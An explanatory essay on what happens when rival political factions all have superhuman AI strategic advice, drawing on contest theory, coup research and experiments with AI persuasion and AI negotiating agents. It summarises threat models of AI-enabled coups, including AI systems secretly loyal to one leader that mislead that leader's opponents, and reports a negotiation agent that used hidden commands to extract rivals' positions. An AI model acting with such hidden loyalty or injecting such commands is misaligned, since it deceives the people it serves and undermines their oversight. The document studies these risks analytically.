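# When rival factions all have superhuman strategic advice: relative and absolute advantage in power struggles

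## What does it mean for all rivals to have superhuman strategic advice?

Strategic advice is help in choosing what to do when the result depends partly on what other people do. Rulers and their opponents have always sought it from ministers, generals, lawyers and pollsters, and its quality has varied a good deal. Recent work on AI and political power considers software that gives superhuman advice, meaning better advice than any human expert. Most of that work focuses on the danger of a single faction having such an adviser while its rivals have none. The case where every serious contender has one gets far less attention, although some of the same authors recommend it as a safeguard.

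### A president, a general and a legislature

Suppose a country has an elected president, a general who commands most of the army, and a legislature that controls the budget and can remove the president. Each consults an AI adviser, and the three advisers are equally good at forecasting, finding the weak points in a plan and drafting a persuasive speech. Each adviser serves its client faithfully. These rivals have *symmetric access*, meaning that all of them can use strategic advice of equal quality.

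The advisers do not change what the three factions already had. The general still has the troops, the president has the office and the public loyalty that comes with it, and the legislature has its legal authority and control of the money. These are *structural resources*, meaning what a faction holds before any planning, including computing power. Good advice may help the legislature resist the general, but it does not supply troops.

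Planning skill needs two measures. *Absolute competence* is how well a faction plans and judges, measured by whether its forecasts come true and its plans would work. *Relative advantage* is being better at this than its rivals, whatever level they have all reached. If the three advisers improve overnight by the same amount, every faction's absolute competence rises but none gains a relative advantage. Relative advantage probably matters most in a fight over a single office. Absolute competence also matters in avoiding a civil war that none of the three wants, where all of them can gain at once. How far a lead in skill or effort turns into victory depends on what economists call a contest success function, a formula that converts the rival sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning.

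Many struggles among the three are lawful. In the unlawful ones, *plotters* try to seize power unlawfully and *defenders* try to keep the constitutional order. Any of the three could be either. A *coup* is an unlawful seizure of power by insiders. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, describes its two main forms in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, which is usually abrupt, senior officers turn the armed forces on the government. In an executive coup, or *self-coup*, the sitting leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until no check remains. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and by 2020 was, in most people's judgement, an authoritarian state. Nobody can put an exact date on a process like that, so it is hard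 for defenders to decide when a run of aggressive but arguable moves has become a seizure of power.

### Perfect planning on both sides

Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, describes the result of everyone planning well as an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no side can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that plotters must move against one of two buildings, north or south, and that the defenders have a single guard force, which can stand at only one of them. The plot succeeds if the chosen building is unguarded and fails otherwise. Without advice, the plotters pick north 60 per cent of the time, and the defenders guard north 70 per cent of the time. A good adviser spots the other side's habit and exploits it.

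| Who has the adviser | Plotters choose north | Defenders guard north | Plot succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 70% | 46% |
| Plotters only | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Defenders only | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When both sides have advisers, the game reaches its equilibrium. Each side uses a *mixed strategy*, choosing among its plans at random with set probabilities so that its rival cannot predict the choice. The defenders now guard each building half the time, so the plotters do equally well at either and have no habit to exploit. Their resulting 50 per cent chance of success is the *value of the game*, the result when both sides play perfectly in a two-sided game where one side wins and the other loses.

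In this example, an exclusive adviser raises the plotters' chance of success from 46 to 70 per cent. Giving the defenders an adviser too removes most of that gain. The plotters' chance does not return to 46 per cent, because that figure depended on the particular mistakes both sides made without advice. Had the plotters leaned towards south instead, they would have started at 54 per cent, and equal advice would have hurt them. The value, by contrast, depends on the structure of the contest. If the walls at south were thicker, so that an attempt there succeeded only half the time even without a guard, perfect play on both sides would leave the plotters one chance in three.

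Real coups fit this picture only in part. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a shift from one equilibrium to another. Soldiers may obey a government they dislike because each expects the others to obey it and punish anyone who does not. If they come to expect everyone else to accept a new ruler, obeying that ruler becomes the safe choice, and the new equilibrium is as stable as the old one. On this account, a minority of the army can defeat a majority whose members do not know they are a majority. When a situation has several equilibria, good planning alone does not determine which one people end up in, and the idea of a single value no longer applies.

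### The warning about exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest statement of the worry about one-sided advice. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power: strategic planning, persuasion, cyber offence and weapons development. Part of the argument concerns loyalty, since AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey one leader openly or serve someone in secret. The other part concerns exclusive access, and it applies even if nobody hands an army over to machines.

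The argument is that the cost of training the best systems keeps rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. Once AI can do AI research, the first project to automate that research may pull far ahead of the others, and governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Within a project, managers will restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few people, while AI replaces the engineers who would otherwise have used them. A handful of executives or officials would then have far better advice than anyone else in the country. They could use it in traditional ways, such as winning elections by large margins, choosing allies, finding legal loopholes and dismantling checks on their power while keeping every step deniable.

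80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the most unequal case as "overwhelming cognitive advantage", a lead in skilled AI labour so large that its holder could persuade others to cede power or could overpower them. The profile concedes that this sounds like science fiction, and it gives reasons why access might stay fairly even. Progress may come to depend less on expensive training and more on running models for longer, which would let more firms compete. Automated research may bring only a brief lead, or commercial competition may keep strong models on sale to everybody.

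Forethought recommends preventing exclusive access to AI abilities by sharing them, with different rules for different abilities. Military research should be limited to a few people and overseen by several government bodies, and cyber skills should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Strategic ability should be shared widely, with the public if possible. Otherwise, developers should offer it to their own boards and employees, auditors, legislators from every party and trusted foreign governments, at the same level available to the head of state and the company's executives. Forethought is unsure how much better than humans AI will become at politics, but it recommends sharing anyway because an exclusive lead might be very dangerous and it expects wide access to do little harm.

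The argument for sharing these abilities is that if everyone had them, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because the various actors "could keep each other in check". This is plausible, since sharing does remove a relative advantage. But the phrase suggests a return to the situation before AI, and the toy game gives some reason to doubt that, because two good advisers produced a new result there. Today's constitutional balance depends partly on plotters planning badly and partly on defenders failing to notice them. Superhuman advice would correct both kinds of error, but not necessarily equally.

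Rivals with equal advice may also differ in their ability to act on it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asks Davidson why other people would not use powerful AI to stop a plotter. Davidson answers that if a leader already controls automated forces or agencies, rivals' AI could analyse and recommend but would have neither the legal authority to act nor access to government-owned hardware. The contest would then be very unequal despite the equal advice. Forethought's report leaves open whether sharing restores the old balance or creates a new one.

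### How good the advice is now

Forecasting and persuasion, two ingredients of strategic advice, can be measured fairly directly. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs regular contests between people and AI bots, the gap between them has almost closed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest round, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, which compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records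 at prediction.

AI is now more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had weeks to prepare. Eight hours of coaching on the AI's methods did not close the gap. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers from a firm that had previously collected for that charity.

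The AI outperformed the coached debaters because it wrote more and faster. Its advantage fell to zero when the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 for the slowed version, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI's influence on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the human persuaders' influence had disappeared by then.

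These results are strong, but they cover only parts of the job. The persuasion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and took place between strangers, whereas an officer deciding whether to follow a general has known the general for years and stands to lose far more than a pound. Forecasting contests use questions about public events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and nobody in them hides the answer or changes course because of the forecast, as people in a plot do. Neither test follows a campaign through months of moves and countermoves. In the AXRP interview, Davidson expected AI to become good at that kind of planning later than at persuasion, because training data contain plenty of conversations and few clean records of a political plan and its results. Every persuasion trial also set AI against humans, and no participant heard two equally good AIs argue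 for and against a policy, so the trials measure a relative advantage and do not test symmetric access.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a contest of persuasion can use the best AI systems, leverage may pass to the companies that build them, because those companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. Equal access among users would not prevent this. Forethought describes a worse variant, in which an AI secretly loyal to one person gives that person's opponents misleading advice. This does not count as symmetric access in the sense used here, because the opponents' adviser is not working for them.

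Equal access also differs from equal use. Forethought points out that factions might share a model while one of them holds most of the inference compute, the computing power that runs a model after its training. That faction could ask the model more questions and let it work longer on each. How a faction is organised also affects how quickly it can act on advice. A general can follow a recommendation within the hour, while several hundred legislators must first agree on whether to trust it. Some users are also better at getting good answers out of AI. In Wilson's results, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind them. Unless stated otherwise, rivals from here on have equal access and make equal use of it.

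## When do equal gains in skill cancel out?

If the president's adviser and the general's adviser improve by the same amount, whether the gains cancel and leave each side's chances unchanged depends on the contest success function, the formula that turns efforts into chances of winning. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) compares these formulas to production functions, which relate a factory's output to its labour and machinery. In a contest function, however, each side's effort lowers the other side's chance of winning.

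Effort here means everything a faction brings to a struggle, once its adviser has helped it use its resources. It is the product of many inputs, just as a sports team's effort on the day depends on its players and on who coached them.

### The ratio form and the difference form

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, introduces the two standard formulas with a puzzle. If two fighters beat one with some known probability, should 1,001 fighters have the same chance against 1,000? Should 2,000 have that chance against 1,000?

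In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980, only the proportion between the two efforts matters:

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

Here A is the attackers' effort, D is the defenders' effort, and p is the attackers' chance of winning, so the defenders' chance is 1 − p. The positive exponent m is the contest's *decisiveness*, or how strongly a lead in effort turns into a lead in winning chances. Under this formula, efforts of 2,000 against 1,000 give the same odds as 2 against 1, while 1,001 against 1,000 is almost even.

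In the difference form only the gap matters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − D)))

A, D and p mean the same as before, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and k is a positive number that sets how decisive each unit of effort is. Now 1,001 against 1,000 gives the same odds as 2 against 1, and a side with 2,000 is almost certain to win against one with 1,000 unless k is tiny.

Both formulas give each side a 50 per cent chance of winning when efforts are equal. If decisiveness is close to zero, the contest is a coin toss whatever anyone does, but if it is extremely high, the side with even the slightest lead is certain to win.

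Hirshleifer (1989) proposed the difference form in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. He found it strange that, in the ratio form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose to a rival that commits even a tiny amount. In the difference form that side keeps some chance, just as a country that surrenders usually keeps something. He expected the ratio form to suit clashes on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose their effect, and the difference form to fit better where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He meant this to apply to lawsuits and political campaigns as well as to armies, and *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer 2000) calls decisiveness a crucial determinant of the outcome in all of these fields.

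A struggle over a constitution seems closer to meeting the conditions for the difference form, because a deposed legislature can meet in a provincial town or abroad, officers do not know one another's loyalties, and a new ruler has a country to run. But good advisers on every side would give everyone better information, and good information is one of the conditions for the ratio form. Advice might therefore change which formula applies, as well as the numbers that go into it.

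### An illustration with resources of 6 and 4

In an invented example, a stronger side has resources of 6 and a weaker side has 4. Before either side gets advice, each side's effort equals its resources, m is 1 and k is 0.2. With these values, both formulas give the stronger side a 60 per cent chance of winning. Both sides then get equally good advisers.

| What advice does for both sides | Stronger side wins, ratio form | Stronger side wins, difference form |
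|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| Doubles each side's effort | 60% | 69% |
| Adds 10 to each side's effort | 53% | 60% |
| Makes the contest five times as decisive | 88% | 88% |

Every row except the top one is an equal improvement, and the results range from 53 to 88 per cent. In the ratio form, doubling cancels exactly, because 12 to 8 is the same proportion as 6 to 4. Adding 10 to each side changes the proportion to 16 to 14, which helps the weaker side. In the difference form, adding 10 cancels, but doubling widens the gap from 2 to 4. Greater decisiveness helps the stronger side under either formula. An equal improvement can therefore preserve, reduce or increase the stronger side's advantage.

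These effects can occur together. If advice adds 10 to each side and raises m from 1 to 3 in the ratio form, the levelling and the amplifying offset each other almost exactly, and the stronger side's chance of winning is again about 60 per cent. An observer who saw the odds unchanged might conclude that advice had made no difference, even though both sides' forces had grown and luck now played a much smaller part in the outcome.

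The ratio form becomes the difference form if effort is measured as the logarithm of troops or money instead of the plain amount. Hwang points out that, since nobody knows the right unit for fighting effort, choosing between the formulas is partly a matter of choosing a unit. Whether two factions have "gained equally" also depends on the unit. If both add a thousand soldiers, they have gained equally in plain numbers, but the smaller army has gained more on the logarithmic scale.

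All this assumes that one of the rivals wins. Jia and colleagues also describe a version of the ratio form in which both sides can fail to win the prize. It adds a constant to the bottom of the formula, which one can think of as the unchanging effort of a third party. Suppose that two factions with efforts of 6 and 4 both want to seize power, and that the constitution survives if neither succeeds. With m at 1 and a constant of 5, the stronger faction wins 40 per cent of the time, the weaker one wins 27 per cent, and the constitution survives the remaining 33 per cent. If advice doubles both factions' efforts, the odds between them stay at three to two, but the constitution's chance drops to 20 per cent because the third party's effort has not grown.

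### Which of these changes would advice make?

Advice may raise decisiveness by preventing mistakes. Jia and colleagues show that the difference and ratio forms both follow if each side's performance combines its effort with a random shock, and the better performance wins. The shock is added to effort in the difference form and multiplies it in the ratio form, and each form needs a particular distribution of shocks. In both, smaller shocks mean higher decisiveness. Some of the shocks in a power struggle are mistakes, as when a general misjudges which regiments will follow him, or a legislature holds the crucial vote when part of its majority is away. Advisers that prevent such mistakes on both sides would shrink the shocks, so the outcome would depend more on resources.

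*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a contest of this kind to model two countries racing towards superintelligence. As the measure of technological uncertainty in its formula approaches zero, the smallest lead in capability becomes a sure win. The model assumes this, though, and the uncertainty is about the technology, not the quality of anyone's planning.

Superhuman advice may not push decisiveness very high, for two reasons. First, some of the luck in politics has nothing to do with planning, since a leader can fall ill at the wrong moment whoever advises him. Second, good advisers sometimes create uncertainty on purpose. In the two-buildings example, the plot had an even chance of succeeding when both sides played perfectly.

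Military history offers the best support for treating advice as a multiplier, something that gets more out of each soldier or dollar. Hwang cites Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel who compared 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argues that doctrine and tactics largely decide modern battles, so much so that superior numbers can be almost irrelevant. Such skill helps a division more than a platoon, and it doesn't help a faction without troops at all. If advice works mainly as a multiplier and the ratio form holds, equal advice cancels completely.

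Two factions may get different multipliers from the same adviser. A general staff that already plans well has less to learn than a ministry that plans badly, and the two sides have different tasks. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, measures this imbalance as a ratio: the effect on insecurity of a small increase in the attacker's AI investment, divided by the effect of an equal increase in the defender's. If the ratio is below 1, the defender's increase reduces insecurity by more than the attacker's raises it. Equal increases offset each other only when the ratio is exactly 1, and it may not be 1 for coups.

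Advice could also substitute for resources that a faction lacks, which is the case for treating it as an addition. A president has a legal office, a press office and an intelligence service, while a small opposition party may have a dozen employees. An AI that can research a constitutional question, analyse a budget and answer voters' letters gives the party something close to the staff it could never afford, but duplicates what the president already has. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised more than professional canvassers without a canvassing organisation behind it. In the ratio form, this kind of help brings the sides closer together.

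However, the help is additive only if both sides get the same absolute amount. Otherwise, a richer faction could run its adviser for more hours in proportion to its budget, and the help would become a multiplier again. Advice also cannot fill every gap, because a party that gains a legal department still has no soldiers and no power to issue orders.

Strategic advice probably does all of these things, in proportions that depend on the kind of struggle. While the factions are fighting over public opinion and the law, much of the work is staff work, where a weaker side could catch up. Once troops are moving, advice mostly improves the use of existing forces, and fewer mistakes on both sides would favour the side with larger forces. Equal advice could therefore help the weaker faction early in a crisis and the stronger one later, though this is a conjecture because nobody has measured the proportions.

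The available measurements come from battles. Hwang estimated decisiveness from 315 battles in seventeenth-century European wars and 188 observations from the Second World War, adjusting for which armies were fighting. In the ratio form, m was estimated at about 0.70 for the seventeenth century and 3.42 for the Second World War. With resources of 6 and 4, the stronger side would win 57 per cent of the time at the lower value of m and 80 per cent at the higher one. Hwang also fitted a hybrid formula to the older battles, with a parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and approaches 1 for the ratio form. The estimate was 1.13, and the ratio form's value of 1 was well within its margin of error.

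The rise from 0.70 to 3.42 may not be due to better planning alone, because weapons, transport and communications changed too. The older data also measure strength by counting men, while the data for the Second World War compare the two sides' combat power. A better measure of strength leaves less of the outcome to attribute to luck, so it could raise the estimate even if battles had not become more decisive.

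Jia and colleagues are cautious about estimates of this kind because effort includes morale, intelligence and logistics, which are hard to measure. Attempts to find the best-fitting formula have produced conflicting answers, and one survey they cite concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic amount of data. Estimation would be even harder for a struggle to control a state, where effort includes the loyalty of judges and the patience of crowds.

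### The cost of staying level

In the illustration, each side's resources were fixed. But factions also choose how much of their resources to commit, and equal advice can change that choice even when the odds stay at 50–50.

Let two equal sides compete for a prize worth V to each of them, in a ratio contest where effort costs one unit of money per unit. A side that spends A expects to gain pV − A. When both sides spend the same amount x, the formula implies that one more unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about m/(4x). Each side keeps adding effort until the last unit only just pays for itself:

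mV/(4x) = 1, so x = mV/4

Each side therefore spends mV/4, and together they use up mV/2 of the prize's value. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, shows that when m is 1, each side spends a quarter of the prize's value. This holds even if one side is much richer, as long as both have that much to spend. Hirshleifer named this result the paradox of power.

The formula holds for m up to 2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the payoff for any number of contestants. With two, each side's average net gain is V(1/2 − m/4), which falls to zero when m is 2. When m is above 2, no fixed level of spending is an equilibrium, so the sides vary their spending at random, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize on average.

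Advice affects this bill very differently depending on how it enters. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and m starts at 1.

| What equal advice does | Each side spends | Each side's average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 |
| Doubles the effect of each unit spent | 25 | 25 |
| Gives each side 10 free units of effort | 15 | 35 |
| Raises m to 2 | 50 | 0 |

Each side wins half the time in every row. An equal multiplier changes neither the odds nor the spending. Free effort lowers spending because each side needs to buy less of its own. Higher decisiveness raises spending because a small lead is worth more and both sides spend more to avoid falling behind. Each side would spend about 18 at the m of 0.70 that Hwang found for seventeenth-century battles, and together they would spend the whole 100 at an m of 3.42.

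In an arms race, both sides would be better off if both spent less, but a side that stopped alone would lose to its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between states this way. A country's security equals its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. When the coefficient is 1, equal gains in capability leave both countries exactly as secure as before, and when it is above 1, equal gains leave both less secure. In both cases the countries have spent resources on the gains and given up some safety, because careful work is slower and neither can risk falling behind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the benefit of racing against a rival that pauses equals the safety given up divided by the uncertainty, so halving the uncertainty doubles the benefit of giving up the same amount of safety.

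Rival factions within a country could waste more than money competing with each other. A general who keeps loyal regiments near the capital has fewer at the border. A legislature that spends its session guarding against the president passes fewer laws. The public is worse off even if the balance of power between the factions never changes.

Equal gains can do more damage in the difference form because they can end a peace, meaning that neither side commits anything to the contest. Peace is never an equilibrium in the ratio form, because a side that makes even the smallest effort against an idle rival wins the entire prize. Hirshleifer showed that it can be an equilibrium in the difference form if the prize is worth no more than 4/k. With k at 0.04 and a prize of 100, both sides can stay idle, and each has an even chance of winning.

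Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, gives each side an ability that multiplies its effort, and shows that raising a side's ability has the same effect as raising the value of the prize to it. If one side's ability quadruples in Hirshleifer's peaceful example, that side spends about 16 and wins 93 per cent of the time, while the other does best to submit without a fight. If the other side's ability also quadruples, the odds return to 50–50, but both sides now have a reason to fight. Each plays a mixed strategy, an outcome that Ewerhart calls war. In this model, sharing strategic AI widely so that rivals keep each other in check does protect the weaker side from domination, but the rivals check each other by fighting. More uncertainty can turn war back into peace, so advisers that reduced luck would make peace harder to keep.

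The link between decisiveness and waste does not always hold. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) studies a contest function with a parameter for how one side's lead affects the other side's efforts. Under suppression, extra effort by the leader makes the trailing side's effort less effective. Under empowerment, it makes the trailing side's effort more effective. Every ratio contest is suppressive by construction, but this function allows both. When costs are known, spending peaks at an intermediate degree of suppression and falls on either side of it. In one of the paper's examples, two politicians compete for office. If donors and media owners want favours from the eventual winner, they support whoever is ahead, and the trailing politician's money buys less. If the media care more about their audience, a clear lead makes scrutiny of the front-runner more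 valuable, and the trailing politician's money buys more. How much two well-advised politicians would waste therefore depends partly on what donors and the media want.

The size of the prize and the length of the struggle also matter. In a ratio contest with constant costs per unit of effort, the contestants together spend the same share of the prize however large it is. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that in a related model, where each further unit of effort costs more than the last, this share rises with the prize, and total spending can exceed the prize's value. This would matter if AI made control of a state more valuable. In struggles that consist of many battles, however, a side that falls behind may become discouraged and spend less. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort approaches the value of the prize only under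 a condition called transient dominance.

With more than two factions, some may not compete at all. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) analyses the difference form for any number of contestants when luck matters very little. Each contestant either sometimes bids close to the second-highest value that anyone places on the prize or always bids nothing, and at least two are in the first group. Even identical contestants can split this way. If a president, a general and a legislature were equally strong and equally well advised, two of them might commit heavily to a fight while the third stayed out.

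## What is a better adviser worth when one side has it, and when both do?

Equal gains cancel under some of contest theory's formulas and not under others, but the theory cannot be used to work out how large the gains are. Researchers can estimate their size from some kinds of dispute, where there are records of what happened when neither side had expert help, when one side had it and when both did. The most useful records involve lawyers, political advertising and, more recently, AI agents that bargain with each other.

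### Lawyers in arbitration

From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey towns that could not agree on pay with their police or firefighters went to final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a wage increase, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) sorts 814 of these cases by which sides had hired a lawyer. It also reports similar figures from three other kinds of dispute.

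| Dispute, and the result measured | No lawyers | Only this side has one | Only the other side has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey wages: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissals: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh court claims: share awarded to plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California child custody: mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

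A lawyer on one side changes these results by 11 to 36 percentage points. When both sides have lawyers, the results are within ten points of those when neither does, and in New Jersey the difference between 41 and 45 per cent is not statistically significant. The custody figures are the least reliable, because fathers who hire lawyers may simply be the ones who want custody.

A lawyer can still be worth a great deal when the other side has one. If the defendant has no lawyer, a Pittsburgh plaintiff gets 60 per cent of the claim alone and 82 per cent with a lawyer. If the lawyer charges the usual third of the award, the plaintiff keeps about 55 per cent, which is less than they would get alone. If the defendant has a lawyer, the plaintiff gets 24 per cent alone and 65 per cent with a lawyer, or about 43 per cent after the fee. A lawyer in that system is therefore useful mainly as protection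 against the other side's lawyer.

Ashenfelter and colleagues describe the New Jersey system as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by choosing a costly option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither chose it. Suppose that a lawyer shifts the expected wage award by *a* in the client's favour and costs *x*, both measured as shares of the wage bill. If only the union hires one, it gains *a* − *x* and the employer loses *a*. If both hire one, the shifts cancel and each side loses *x*. As long as *x* is smaller than *a*, each side does better by hiring a lawyer, whether or not the other side has one.

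Lawyers' fees in New Jersey were small compared with the gains. In the 620 cases that recorded both offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that a union's lawyer added 2.12 percentage points to the wage increase that arbitrators favoured, and that an employer's lawyer reduced it by 2.48. They valued a permanent raise of one per cent at perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. For a force of 50, the union lawyer's effect was therefore worth over $200,000, while a typical fee was about $5,000.

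When Ashenfelter and Bloom first made this argument, in a 1993 working paper, they did not test whether unions and employers responded to the incentive to hire lawyers. The full record shows that they did, but slowly. Both sides had lawyers in only 30 per cent of cases in 1978, and it was the mid-1990s before each side used one in about 90 per cent. In the meantime, unions hired lawyers more often than employers did, and employers won only 39 per cent of cases over the whole period. Although either side could hire a lawyer from the start, it took well over a decade for both to do so equally often.

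The sides did not hire lawyers at random, and lawyers may have turned down weak cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this selection matters less in wage disputes than in custody or dismissal cases, because a lawyer can strengthen a wage case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. Randomised trials in other disputes also tend to find that having a lawyer helps. In the early years, lawyers in New Jersey seem to have helped both sides somewhat. Employers with lawyers offered about 0.6 percentage points more than those without, which narrowed the disagreement, but this effect disappeared after 1983.

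### Advertising in presidential elections

An election campaign is closer to a struggle for power than a wage dispute is, and its advertising lets researchers separate the effect of one side's advertising lead from the effect of the total amount of advertising. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) uses the way American regulators divide counties into television markets. Campaigns buy advertisements for whole markets, so neighbouring counties in the same state but different markets can see very different numbers of them. In the last sixty days of the 2008 campaign, stations in the market that includes Fayette County, Illinois, broadcast thousands of presidential advertisements, while those in neighbouring Shelby County's market broadcast fewer than twenty. There are 5,924 such county-level comparisons across the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and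 2012.

The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout. Places with more advertising had higher turnout, probably because campaigns advertise most where people are likely to vote anyway, but the difference nearly vanished between neighbouring counties. But when the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin improved by about half a percentage point. Much of this gain seems to have come from a change in who voted, as the leading candidate's supporters became more likely to turn out than the rival's.

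Half a point could decide a very close election, but it is a small effect for such a large lead, since adults in the average county saw only 71 presidential advertisements each. Spenkuch and Toniatti also found suggestive evidence that each extra advertisement has about the same effect as the one before. This fits the difference form of the contest function better than the ratio form, because a lead of 22 advertisements would have the same effect however many were shown overall.

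The case also gives a rough idea of what better advice was worth. Barack Obama's campaign estimated that data analysis made its television advertising about 14 per cent more efficient in 2012 than in 2008. Suppose two campaigns each show the average adult 35 advertisements. If one becomes 14 per cent more efficient, it gains the equivalent of about five more advertisements per adult, worth roughly a tenth of a point. If both improve equally, neither gains an advantage. But if one already shows the average adult 22 more advertisements than the other, the same improvement on both sides makes its lead equivalent to about 25. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a much better adviser might improve the message as well as its placing.

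### AI agents on both sides of a bargain

Evidence from lawyers and campaigns shows what human experts can do for rival sides. The persuasion trials set AI against humans. In negotiation experiments, AI agents act for both sides, and researchers can change only one side's model.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each person's agent had $100 to spend, and no humans were involved once the bargaining began. Anthropic ran four parallel markets. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents made 186 deals in the one market whose results counted.

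For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial given a mean price of about $20. If the two effects add up, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents.

People with the weaker agent did not notice that they were doing worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A faction might likewise not notice that its rivals had a better adviser, which would make equal access hard to verify from results alone.

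*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a larger test, with 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. In one part of the experiment, both sides used either GPT-5.2 or the weaker GPT-5-mini.

| Who has the stronger model | Buyer's share of the joint gain |
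|---|---|
| Neither | 41.9% |
| Buyer only | 52.3% |
| Seller only | 35.2% |
| Both | 37.9% |

The stronger model helped whichever side had it, and giving it to both sides removed most of the effect. The buyer was still four points worse off than before either side had the stronger model. The seller gained more from it, partly by holding out longer.

When both sides used the same model, their starting positions had a large effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly delay would reduce each side's profit. Buyers took 71 per cent of the joint gain when delay hurt the seller much more, and 40 per cent when it hurt the buyer much more. The design explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in shares. Of that explained part, the difference in patience accounted for 90 per cent, the models' capability for 8 per cent, and who made the first offer for almost none. Most of the variation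 came from other things, including the habits of particular models.

In theory, perfectly rational bargainers would divide the gain even more unequally: a patient buyer would get about 91 per cent and an impatient buyer about 13 per cent. All nine models reached more even splits than this. If future models bargain more rationally, equal advice may make starting positions matter more than they do now.

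The effect of being buyer or seller varies more. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models captured more of the gain as sellers than as buyers, and in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. But when Liang and Xu put the same model on both sides, the buyer got 38 per cent of the gain with GPT-5.2 and 91 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Two factions with identical advisers could get very unequal results if the shared model bargained better in one role. Models of similar rank may also be unevenly matched. In 1,440 negotiations between the three companies' flagships, Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 per cent of the gain as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent.

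The instructions people give a model can also matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used GPT-4o-mini. The competition produced about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan puts the final total at more than 180,000. Friendly agents reached more deals, while dominant ones claimed more from the deals they reached. The agent that claimed the most used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with, and it did not win overall. The winning agent had instructions to prepare thoroughly before negotiating and to protect its plans from such attacks.

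In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices. Those instructions came from interviews of less than ten minutes, whereas the competitors had days to test and revise theirs.

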